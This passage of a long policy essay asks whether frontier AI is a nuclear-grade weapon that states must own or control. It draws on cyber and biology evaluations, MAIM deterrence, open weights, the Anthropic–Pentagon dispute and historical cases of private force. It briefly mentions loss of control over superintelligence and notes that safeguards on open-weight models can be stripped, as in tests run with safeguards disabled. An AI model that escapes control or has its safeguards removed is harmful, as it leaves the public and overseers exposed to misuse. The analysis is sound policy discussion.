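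So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* reports that SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. This counts against the interpretation that laboratory skill comes only from hands-on practice, in which case better models would make little difference. Developers can correct wrong advice, and the test scores suggest that they have been doing so. The trial is therefore good evidence about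 the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence about those of late 2026.

Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* acknowledges that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself or releasing a pathogen. But people have used AI for cruder weapons. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, using several companies' models for purposes including designing explosives. The article also quotes Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, who expects an AI model to cause the kind of alarm about biology that Mythos caused about cybersecurity. He says "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident" is possible within a year.

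### Deterrence and the threat of sabotage

A nuclear weapon deters attack because its owner can retaliate with unbearable force. AI Frontiers describes the weapon's value as binary, since even an old, crude bomb transforms how other states treat a country that had none. That is why Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. AI's military value, by contrast, rises gradually with its performance, and a model that was impressive two years ago gives its owner little protection today.

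Cyber weapons, the most developed of AI's offensive uses, have a further weakness as deterrents. A state can parade a missile through its capital and still be able to use it, but if it proves that it can get into a rival's power grid, the rival learns where to look and can repair the flaw.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the fullest argument for nuclear-style deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Their main concern is superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think a state that tried to build it alone would endanger every other state, because it would either lose control of the system, putting everyone at risk, or keep control and be able to threaten its rivals' survival.

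Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded. They could hack the training process to corrupt it, damage the equipment, or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no state would dare to attempt such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments agree in advance on which provocations would bring which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

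In the Cold War, each side's nuclear weapons deterred the other from attacking. Under MAIM, the deterrent is the threat of cyberattacks or missile strikes on an AI project. A closer precedent is the long effort to stop Iran from getting a bomb. Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges at Natanz, yet years later American and Israeli forces were still attacking the site. Sabotage delayed the programme without ending it, and Iran, unlike the United States and China, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

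A nuclear-armed government might not believe a rival's threat to bomb its data centres, because the attack could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Covert hacking is safer for the attacker, but the victim may recover quickly.

It would also be hard to know when to act. Sensors can detect a nuclear test, but a training run for a dangerous model may look much like a harmless one. After training, the developer can copy the weights to other sites, so destroying the original data centre achieves little. A rival that takes the threat seriously therefore has to strike early, when it has the least information. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize much of this. They list setting thresholds and watching rival projects among the open-ended problems that technical fixes cannot solve, and they warn that a state may be tempted to act "before their window closes".

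MAIM nevertheless gives governments an interest in private AI projects. Private ownership would not stop a foreign state from attacking a data centre. If a firm's research could provoke an attack on the country where it operates, that country's government has a reason to supervise the research, whether or not anyone calls the model a weapon.

### Whether a lead in AI could be decisive

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower most opponents but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. It might have far better drones, for example, or a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear retaliation, because it could find the submarines and mobile launchers that carry its rivals' nuclear weapons or shoot down whatever they fired.

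They think the nuclear comparison may understate the advantage of being the only owner of superintelligence. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it could not keep the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe. They argue that superintelligence would speed up every later military invention and could leave its sole owner as far ahead of its rivals as the conquistadors were of the Aztecs.

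Nearly every step in this argument is a forecast, and Hendrycks and colleagues mostly write "could" and "might". None of the government tests described above shows a model finding submarines or defeating a missile attack. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage but calls the concept "ambiguous and unproven".

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, an essay on the Anthropic dispute, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that any developer will get far enough ahead. He agrees that if only one company could build nuclear weapons, the government would not let it claim a veto over their use. But Anthropic has about half a dozen competitors, and the Pentagon could buy from one of them instead. Events support him on this point, since OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work on the day the talks with Anthropic collapsed.

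Dwarkesh says he would change his mind if one organization alone could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and had a large enough lead to take over the world. He would then find it unacceptable for that organization to be a private company. His disagreement with Thompson is therefore mostly about how many firms will reach the frontier.

A gap of a few months between AI developers might become impossible to close if AI began to accelerate its own development, because the leader could pull further ahead each month. Without such acceleration, competitors have little to fear from a lead that small.

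States are much less evenly matched than the leading companies. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Most other countries depend on one or the other for access. This gives the two governments considerable leverage, but well short of the total domination that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind.

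### Why AI is harder to contain

Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons largely by controlling the material needed to make them. Enriched uranium is difficult to produce and, unlike a computer file, cannot be copied. About eighty years after Hiroshima, nine states have nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments could control advanced chips much as they control uranium. Governments could track the chips, stop smugglers, and require chips to report their location. The concentrated supply chain would make this easier, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. AI Frontiers replies that people have smuggled restricted chips into China in large numbers, that Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

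Chip controls are more useful for limiting who can train the next frontier model than for containing an existing one. A thief needs only the weights and enough computers to run them, and some developers give the weights away. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that when a developer publishes weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Anyone can also remove the safeguards.

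AISI compared leading open-weight models with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The open models it tested in mid-2026 had about the same cyber abilities as closed models released four to seven months before them. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute warned that open models might not catch up as quickly with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large advances.

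An assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 gave an early answer. Its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights later that month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on The Last Ones and on a benchmark of 41 software flaws, where the task was to turn each flaw into a working attack. These are the main results in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

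| Measure | Kimi K3 | Best closed US models | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |
| Full completions of The Last Ones (of 10 attempts) | 1 | 6 to 7 | not given |
| Flaws for which the model achieved the most serious kind of attack (of 41) | 0 | 20 on average | not given |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but it once completed an attack that no model could complete at the start of the year, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once someone had given it initial access. They had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the table compares what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Haigh expects open models to reach cyber ability comparable to that of the much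 stronger GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027.

Falling prices also help capabilities spread. Dwarkesh estimates that a given level of AI ability becomes about ten times cheaper every year. AISI found a larger drop on the cyber tasks that both Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro could solve every time. Each task cost an average of $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro, which came out five months later. But the cost of training the most advanced models rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

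This pattern makes it hard for Thompson's and Smith's fears to come true at the same time. While only frontier models have a capability, a few companies control it, and a government can inspect, bargain with or take over those companies. Within a year or so, anyone may be able to get the capability, and taking over its original developer would then no longer contain it. State ownership could at most delay the spread, and only if foreign developers did not publish equivalent models.

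During that delay, private custody gives defenders one advantage, which is that a company can monitor the use of its own service. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign this way. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence research institute RUSI, observes that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. This may be partly because nobody can see what a criminal does with an open model on a private computer.

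### A bomb or an industrial revolution

AI also differs from nuclear arms in that most of its users are civilians doing ordinary work. Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, but AI Frontiers points out that it supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and that its most important geopolitical application is the bomb.

Dwarkesh thinks industrialization is a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons. Steam power and mass production changed the whole economy and eventually the balance of power between nations. He argues that Thompson's logic would have let a government requisition any factory and destroy any manufacturer that refused its terms. Free societies instead restricted particular weapons and destructive uses, even though industry also produced aerial bombing, chemical weapons and the nuclear bomb. Dwarkesh wants the same approach to AI. He would ban cyberattacks, for instance,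 whether a person or a machine carried them out, and limit what governments may do with AI, especially in surveillance.

One could reply that a general technology can contain weapon-grade parts. Nuclear physics has many peaceful uses, but governments still guard enriched uranium. In Dwarkesh's own historical account, societies left most of industry in private hands but placed nuclear weapons under much stricter control. Calling AI a general technology therefore does not show that every part of it should stay private.

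The harder problem is separating the dangerous part of an AI model from the rest. Nuclear weapons are distinct from civilian products such as tractors, and inspectors can tell a power station's fuel from weapons-grade uranium. In a frontier model, the skill that finds a software flaw for an attacker is largely the same skill that helps a programmer repair it. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told The Irish Times that the information used to make a biological weapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. A government that took control of a model's dangerous capabilities would therefore take control of useful ones too.

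Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have begun to separate legitimate from harmful uses by vetting customers who want their most advanced capabilities and monitoring accounts for misuse. A hospital laboratory can therefore get help that an unvetted user of the same model cannot. This works only while the developer keeps control of the model's weights, so this middle course is available only for closed models.

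### What is established and what is forecast

As of December 2026, the claim that AI could cause deaths on a nuclear scale, through either cyberattacks or biology, is a forecast. Frontier models can carry out complex attacks on simulated company networks without human help, for a few hundred dollars or less. It is uncertain whether they can do the same against alert defenders, and even less certain whether they could then cause mass casualties. In biology, models have shown expert knowledge, but the best laboratory trial of novices found that AI did not clearly increase the number who finished their tasks.

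The evidence that AI can give a country a decisive advantage is weak, since that would require superintelligence or a lead that keeps growing. The evidence that AI works as a deterrent is weaker still, because even Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on other weapons for deterrence. The record also suggests that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Closed models remain governable for now, but rivals have reproduced their abilities within months, while only nine countries have nuclear weapons after eight decades.

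The first premise is that frontier AI "is, or soon will be" a weapon of nuclear importance. On this evidence, the claim about the present is false. The prediction is harder to dismiss, because AISI wrongly expected the Zero Energy test to remain unsolved through the year, and progress has twice been faster than it estimated. But those surprises all came in cyber tests, so they are weak evidence about when, or whether, AI will let one company overpower a state.

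## The state's monopoly on force

Even if AI gives one company enough power to resist a government, as forecast, the argument still depends on its second premise, that a state cannot tolerate an independent holder of such power. Smith bases this premise on the state's monopoly on force, but his version is stronger than the usual one.

### Weber's definition and Hobbes's reason

The standard definition of the state comes from *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), by the German sociologist Max Weber. Weber thought that no set of goals could define the state, so he defined it by its special means, physical force. A state, he wrote, is "a human community that (successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical ..." within a given territory.

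The words "claims" and "legitimate" are both important here. A state claims the right to decide who may use violence, but it does not need to hold every weapon. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick repeats his colleague Marshall Cohen's observation that a state can exist while groups such as the Mafia and the Ku Klux Klan also use force inside its borders. The claim also covers only legitimate force, meaning force that people accept as rightful. An armed robber breaks the state's rules but does not claim to take the state's place.

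Smith leaves out both words. In Noahpinion he writes that a nation-state must have "a monopoly on the use of force", and he asks whether a private militia could defeat it, which is a question about strength. Weber's "successfully" leaves some room for that question, since a government that loses every battle cannot sustain its claim. But being strong enough to overthrow a government is different from challenging its authority. Most national armies could overthrow their own governments, but people don't regard them as rival states.

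Weber's definition also allows other institutions and individuals to use force, but "only to the extent to which the state permits it". This covers bodyguards, hunters and the armed crew of a cash van, and Weber does not say that the state must own their guns.

Weber's history of the modern state helps Smith more than Weber's definition of the state does. According to Weber, the modern state began when monarchs expropriated the lords who had owned the means of war and administration in their own right. A king who fed and armed his soldiers from his own stores no longer had to share power with an independent aristocracy. Weber compares this to capitalists separating craftsmen from their tools. On this account, private ownership of the means of war was an obstacle to the modern state. But Weber is describing how European rulers gained control, and a state that already has control can license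 a private owner without returning to feudalism.

The classic argument for a single power comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people compete for wealth and honour, and cannot rely on one another's promises unless somebody can enforce them: "covenants, without the sword, are but words". If two parties with their own forces disagree, they have no judge to turn to and must fight. Hobbes blamed the English Civil War on the opinion that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared sovereign power. He also thought that whoever commands the armed forces is sovereign, whatever his constitutional title.

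Hobbes would have distrusted a frontier AI company. In the chapter of *Leviathan* on what dissolves states, he warns against towns rich enough to pay for a great army and compares large numbers of corporations to worms in a man's entrails. He also warns against monopolies that gather too much of a country's treasure in a few private hands.

But in the same chapter Hobbes condemns much of the American system of government. He denies that sovereign power can be divided, and says that a country where one body raises money, another commands and several together make the laws has split into factions. The US Constitution divides power roughly this way, and it has lasted for more than two centuries with one civil war. Hobbes also rejects any property right that holds against the sovereign. An American who appeals to him therefore has to keep the narrower point that armed parties need a common judge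 and drop the claim that one person or body must hold all power.

Hobbes calls it seditious for private people to judge right and wrong for themselves, except "in such cases as are not determined by the Law". In the Pentagon dispute, no law passed by Congress required an AI developer to sell its model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Even a strict Hobbesian could therefore accept Anthropic's refusal until Congress passed such a law.

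### Privateers

Governments have often let private owners wage war. Article I, section 8 of the US Constitution gives Congress the power to grant letters of marque and reprisal, which authorize private citizens to capture enemy ships. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Letters of Marque and Reprisal (Part 1)* (2025), the shipowners, called privateers, equipped their vessels at their own expense and kept a large part of the proceeds from selling captured ships and cargo. The government decided whom they could attack, and a captain who captured ships without a commission was a pirate. During the Revolutionary War, Congress also made applicants post a bond and told commanders how they could subdue a British vessel.

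Privateering was effective. In the War of 1812, American privateers captured more than three times as many British ships as the US Navy did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Letters of Marque and Reprisal (Part 2)* (2025). The framers of the Constitution worried much more about who issued letters of marque than about who owned the ships. They barred the states from issuing them because one state's privateers could draw the whole country into a war.

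Governments turned against privateering because it damaged trade and encouraged plunder. In 1856 a group of maritime powers signed the *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*, whose first article reads, "Privateering is, and remains, abolished". It bound only the states that joined, which eventually numbered about 55. The United States did not join because President Franklin Pierce feared that a ban would favour European countries with stronger navies, which did not need private ships. Congress last authorized letters of marque during the Civil War, but Abraham Lincoln never issued any, and the country later built a large navy.

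The power to grant letters of marque is still in the US Constitution, and some members of Congress have proposed using it against terrorists, pirates and hackers. A company with such a letter could in principle own AI agents and send them against a foreign hacking group with the state's permission. International law probably would not allow this now, but the arrangement would fit Weber's definition of the state.

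### The East India Company

The English East India Company went much further than any privateer. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia, and later monarchs allowed it to raise troops and make war. By the early nineteenth century it governed much of India and had an army of about 200,000 men. Shareholders owned the company, and its directors in London were supposed to decide how it used this power. But letters took months to arrive, so the company's officials in India often started wars before explaining their reasons to London.

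Parliament took control of the East India Company in stages. In 1772 the company was close to bankruptcy and asked for a public loan. Parliament agreed, but the Regulating Act of 1773 required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about political and military affairs. In 1784 Parliament created a Board of Control, run by the government, which could direct the company's civil and military policy. The same law barred the company's governors from starting most wars without orders from London. The company lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped trading after 1833, but it continued to govern. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and the next year Parliament transferred its territories and army to the Crown.

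The state therefore gained control of use 74 years before it took ownership. It acted because of debt, misrule and finally a rebellion against the company. The company never tried to overthrow the government in London. Its influence there came from money, since many members of Parliament owned its stock, and had little to do with its army in Bengal.

### Private military companies and arms makers

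Private military companies sell armed services under contract. The American firm Blackwater guarded US diplomats in Iraq with its own employees and equipment. The guards protected the people the State Department chose, but decided for themselves when to shoot. In September 2007 they killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. American prosecutors brought charges because the guards had used unauthorized force, and a jury convicted four of them in 2014. President Trump pardoned the four in 2020.

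Russia's Wagner Group is closer to what Smith fears. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, commanded tens of thousands of fighters in Ukraine, while the Russian state supplied most of the money and many of the weapons. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered Wagner's men to sign contracts with the ministry. Prigozhin refused, seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent an armed column towards Moscow, but called off the march within a day. He died in a plane crash two months later, and the state took command of most of what remained of Wagner.

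Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner Group was a clear case of a private force rivalling a state, but the danger came from his command of the men more than from private ownership. Russia had paid for the force and had armed much of it. A government that took legal title to an AI company but could not direct the people who ran its models would have a similar weakness.

Arms manufacturers own factories, designs and undelivered weapons, and some of them could equip a small army. Governments tolerate this because the manufacturers have no troops, need licences and sell mostly to states, which decide what to do with the weapons after delivery. The US War Department took over the gunmaker Smith & Wesson in 1918 to keep production going after the company rejected a ruling by the wartime labour board, not because it feared a coup.

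### Starlink in Ukraine

A reader commenting on Smith's essay in Noahpinion raised a more recent case, that of Elon Musk "basically conducting foreign policy with Starlink." The reader disliked this and thought that a government that nationalized AI should nationalize satellites too. Starlink is the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, and Ukraine's army came to depend on it for communications soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022.

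In September 2022, Ukraine sent drone boats packed with explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, where Starlink did not work. Ukrainian officials asked Musk to switch it on there, and he refused. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Ukraine had decided on the attack, but Musk could stop it from using Starlink to carry it out because SpaceX owned the satellites.

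The US government responded as a customer. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract to buy Starlink service for Ukraine. The service had depended partly on donations, and the contract made some of it a contractual obligation. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said the military needed assurances that commercial systems would be available if it was going to rely on them in operations.

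Musk's refusal had a large effect on a country at war, but he did not claim independence from his own government. He said he would have switched the service on if the US president had ordered it. A company can therefore hold something close to a veto over one state's military operations while accepting the authority of another. Anthropic's position was different because it refused its own government.

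### What states will not tolerate and what they must not

Thompson's claim about rival powers is mainly a prediction. He writes in Stratechery that "the ones with guns aren't going to tolerate it". Smith thinks a state needs the monopoly on force whether or not its rulers are inclined to insist on it.

History supports a milder prediction than Thompson's choice between subservience and destruction. Britain lived with a private army for about two centuries, and the American government relied on privateers in several wars. Governments tolerated private force while it was useful, aimed mostly at foreigners, and dependent on them for legal permission or money. They intervened when it became expensive, embarrassing or disobedient. A few famous cases cannot prove a general rule, but in most of these the state extended its control through licences, supervision and contracts.

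Smith's claim needs narrowing too. Britain continued to make laws and defend itself while the East India Company had a huge army, so a state can function alongside private force. Smith could fairly reply that this army was on another continent and could not have conquered England. A better version of his claim is that a state cannot survive a force that can defeat it at home and does not answer to it. This is almost true by definition, because a government that somebody else can overrule at will no longer governs. But it applies only to a company with such power, and no AI developer has it now.

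If one did, competition would not necessarily solve the problem. Dwarkesh objected that the Pentagon can always buy from another developer. But Smith imagines a future in which several companies each control a superintelligence, and he describes their leaders as "warlords" to whom every government on Earth is subordinate. Having more suppliers would help a government buy AI, but it would not protect the government from companies that were all more powerful than it was. Smith's argument is stronger on this point if his forecast about superintelligence is right.

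### From a possible rival to a subordinate

Thompson argues that because AI could support a rival power, Anthropic must accept a "subservient position". Anthropic was already subordinate to the state in the sense that it had to obey the law. Unlike Prigozhin, who took his dispute to Rostov with tanks, it sued the government in the government's own courts. Thompson wants the company to go further and leave decisions about use to Congress and the president even where no law requires it.

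Nozick describes the state's monopoly on force as a monopoly on deciding who may use force and when. A person can violate it by using force without permission, and a group that uses no force can violate it by setting itself up as an alternative authority on when force is proper. Nozick is unsure whether a state must claim the right to punish the second kind of violator, but he doubts that any state would leave a significant group of them alone.

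Anthropic did not use force, so the charge against it has to be that it set itself up as an alternative authority, meaning one that claims to bind people who have not agreed to its rulings. Its contract terms did express a judgement about which military uses were acceptable, but they bound only those who signed the contract and governed only what the department could do with Claude. Anthropic did not tell soldiers to disobey or claim that the department was forbidden to build an autonomous weapon with another company's model.

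Michael's complaint about missile defence is the best evidence for the other side. If officers had to call Anthropic during an attack to find out whether they could fire, the company would have had a place in the chain of command, deciding on a particular use of force, and Nozick's description would fit. But the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought such a role. A restriction written in advance limits what the customer is buying without giving the seller a right to approve each strike.

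Other companies have refused to supply the state's use of force without becoming its rivals. Over the past 15 years, drug manufacturers have stopped American states from buying their products for executions, which are a very clear example of legitimate force in Weber's sense. In 2016 Pfizer blocked such sales, closing the last open-market source of federally approved drugs for lethal injection. Some states postponed executions, some bought from small pharmacies whose names they kept secret, and in 2024 Alabama carried out an execution with nitrogen gas. The refusals obstructed a lawful policy, but the states kept the power to execute or pardon prisoners.

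Thompson's remedy also does not match his fear. If frontier AI could support a private power base, the danger lies in what the company could do with its model, and removing the two restrictions on the military would not reduce that danger. OpenAI, which did reach an agreement with the department, still owns its models and decides how to develop them. A government worried about a private rival would have more reason to inspect what developers build, secure their computers and limit what they may do with their own systems. It might also want to act early, since a company already stronger than the state could ignore any new law. This is a serious argument for supervising every frontier developer, including those that agree to all of the military's requests.

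### When a refusal becomes a veto

The best reply on the government's behalf is that a buyer can get around a refusal only if it can find the same thing elsewhere in time. If one supplier has the only version that works, and the buyer has built its operations around it, then refusing to sell for a purpose in practice forbids that purpose, whatever the supplier intends.

Torenberg (2026) makes the point with a thought experiment in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*. He works at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and defence companies. He imagines that in 1945 a private corporation, not the government, has built the atomic bomb. President Truman wants to buy two bombs to avoid an invasion of Japan that could kill an enormous number of people. The company agrees to sell them for a demonstration over an uninhabited area, but installs a switch that disarms each bomb near any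 population centre. It also keeps its own arsenal, where it can turn the switch off. Torenberg asks what Truman should do, and says that anyone who objects to government control must explain why somebody else deserves the power.

Most people, including many who think Truman should not have bombed Hiroshima, would not want him to accept those terms. But Anthropic, unlike the company in Torenberg's example, had competitors, could not enforce its conditions by switching off a deployed copy of Claude, and had no weapon that could destroy a city. Starlink in 2022 was closer to the example than Claude was, because SpaceX ran the network and could decide minute by minute where it worked.

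The government did depend on Claude for a while, and the six-month phase-out suggests that it did not expect to replace the model immediately. But if law and policy already barred the two excluded uses, as Michael maintained, a veto would not have stopped any current operation, and the department was protecting its future options. Those options have some value to a military that plans decades ahead, but the need to protect them was hardly an emergency.

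The state can also remedy its dependence on a supplier without coercing the supplier. Ball, whose essay Noahpinion quotes at length, conceded that it "does not sound right" for a company to set policy limits on the military. He argued that the department should have cancelled the contract and announced that it would not accept such terms. Thompson himself allowed in Stratechery that removing Claude from the military's systems and replacing it with an alternative could be seen as the proper end of the dispute.

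A more durable remedy is for the government to hold the weights itself. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open-weight models suit a government that wants control, because a vendor cannot withdraw them or change their terms, and they remain available if the vendor goes bankrupt. Grogan overstates the case by claiming that open models have reached the frontier. In AISI's tests, the best of them were several months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, a gap that could matter in a war. A fixed copy also goes out of date, so the government would still need a supplier for newer models. But an older model it already holds may be enough to keep its military working while it finds another supplier.

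These remedies work only if the government can find another supplier. They would fail if one developer gained a long lead, or if every capable developer insisted on the same restrictions. In the second case, the companies would still only be withholding a service, but the government's only options would be to build its own model or persuade Congress to compel a sale. The case for compulsion is therefore much stronger against a sole supplier of something the country urgently needs than against one of several competing firms.

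## How the law reserves nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Smith's third premise, a claim about existing law, is correct for nuclear weapons. U.S. law (42 U.S.C. § 2122) makes it a crime for anyone, inside or outside the United States, to knowingly make, acquire, possess or use an atomic weapon, or to help develop one. The minimum sentence is 25 years in prison.

The ban, set out in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, applies to any "person", which the Act defines to include not only private citizens but also companies, the American states, foreign governments and every federal agency except the one that builds the bombs. That agency, now the Department of Energy, may build them only with the president's consent, renewed at least once a year. The armed forces may have them only when the president orders it. American law therefore reserves nuclear weapons for a few federal bodies acting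 under the president, not for the state as a whole.

Smith is wrong about the tank. Federal law treats a working main gun as a destructive device, but a private person can own one where state law allows it, after registering it and paying a $200 tax. A better example would be the shoulder-fired missile that can bring down an airliner. In 2004 Congress banned private possession of guided anti-aircraft missiles, except by companies working under a government contract. Such a missile is far less destructive than a nuclear bomb and contains nothing as rare as plutonium. Congress can therefore reserve a conventional weapon to the government by naming it in a statute, but no statute yet does this for AI.

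### From state ownership to licences

Congress first put nuclear technology under almost complete state ownership. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it title to all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. The government compensated anyone who already owned some. The Commission could let a laboratory keep its material, but the Commission still owned it.

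The Act also made the Commission the owner of the plants that made this material, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Researchers and hospitals could apply for material, but the Commission could never give one applicant enough to build a weapon. Congress also revoked patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for making the material, and paid the patent owners.

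The government had paid for the wartime bomb project, so the Act mostly moved property from the army to the Commission. A similar law for AI would instead have to take models and data centres from the companies that paid for them. Congress also listed strengthening "free competition in private enterprise" among the Act's aims in 1946, and told the Commission not to issue licences that would foster a monopoly.

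In 1954 Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel. A licence could last up to 40 years, and the Atomic Energy Commission could not license a company under foreign control. Licensees had to follow safety rules and share technical information with the government.

Ten years later, Congress passed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act, which ended the requirement that the government own the fuel. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, President Johnson (1964) called that requirement "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and said the government would keep the control it needed. The Commission still licensed every holder and could requisition material if it paid compensation. Private ownership soon became compulsory for power companies. After 1970 the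 Commission could generally supply their reactors only by selling the fuel, and it had to end its existing leases by mid-1973.

Private companies also moved into the most sensitive parts of the nuclear business. In *Statement by the President on the First Privately Owned Facility*, Johnson welcomed a privately owned plant for reprocessing used reactor fuel, a process that can separate plutonium. Under the U.S. Code's *Production facilities*, the government still owns all plants that make significant amounts of bomb material, except licensed plants and a few others. Centrus Energy, a publicly traded company, enriches uranium in Ohio under such a licence.

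Congress abandoned state ownership of nuclear fuel within 18 years but kept the ban on private bombs. Licences, inspections and the power to take material back gave the government the control it wanted over civilian nuclear technology. This history supports Smith's view that a state will not let private owners have the most dangerous weapons. But it also suggests that a state can leave the underlying technology in private hands, even when it can produce the ingredients of a bomb.

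### Companies that build the bomb

Employees of private companies have handled American nuclear weapons from the start. Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy who later ran Centrus, writes in *Putting [the Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* that President Franklin Roosevelt brought the chemical companies DuPont and Union Carbide into the wartime project because the government lacked the technical and managerial capacity to do the work itself. Today, he writes, more than 95,000 contractors staff the Department of Energy's laboratories and weapons sites, and about 14,000 federal officials are supposed to supervise them.

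The government owns the site, the machines, the nuclear material and the finished weapons. A company or group of companies supplies the managers and workers, and the government pays the contractor's costs plus a fee. At the Pantex plant in Texas, a private consortium's employees assemble and dismantle nuclear warheads. Since 1946 the law has required production contracts of this kind to forbid subcontracting without permission and to give government inspectors access to the work.

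The government owns the weapons in these plants, the contractor's employees have everyday custody of them, and the president controls their use. This is lawful under the exception in the ban on atomic weapons, because the contractor works for an agency that the president has authorized.

A contractor can also leave. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State for a fee of one dollar, and when it left in 1946, General Electric took them over. In 2021, Britain's defence ministry took back management of the country's nuclear weapons establishment from a consortium led by Lockheed Martin. Neither government had to force a company to stay, because it owned everything the company had been operating.

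The Pentagon's arrangement for Claude was almost the reverse. Anthropic owned the model, and the department had custody of the copies it used. When the two sides fell out, the department could not hire another company to keep developing Claude. To use the nuclear arrangement for AI, a government would need to own a frontier model and could then pay a private company to improve and run the model.

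### Information that is secret from birth

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but information about nuclear weapons is secret by default. Under the 1954 Act, "Restricted Data" means all data on how to design, make or use atomic weapons, on producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and on using those materials to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that the data need not come from the government or from research it paid for. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because a physicist's private notes could be secret from the moment they are written. Disclosing it is a crime if the person has reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation.

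The government tested this doctrine against a magazine in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the principles of the hydrogen bomb and said he had used only unclassified sources. The editors of *The Progressive*, a political monthly, wanted to show that nuclear secrecy did not work, and sent his article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that it contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

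In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) blocked a magazine from publishing Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. The judge accepted that some of the information was already public but found that Morland had combined it with important concepts that were not. He found that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner, although it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled scientists. He also reasoned that a later court could correct a wrongful ban on publication, while the harm from a nuclear war would be irreversible.

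According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the ban lasted six months and nineteen days. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* describes how it ended. Physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper then published a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that also revealed the secret. The government dropped the case, an appeals court cancelled the injunction, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

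The case is therefore a weak precedent. No higher court decided whether the government may treat privately discovered information as secret from birth, and a cancelled order by one trial judge does not bind other judges. The case also showed that a court could stop a single publisher that had announced its plans, but could do nothing once several people had the same information and were willing to share it.

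### Whether a model could be born secret

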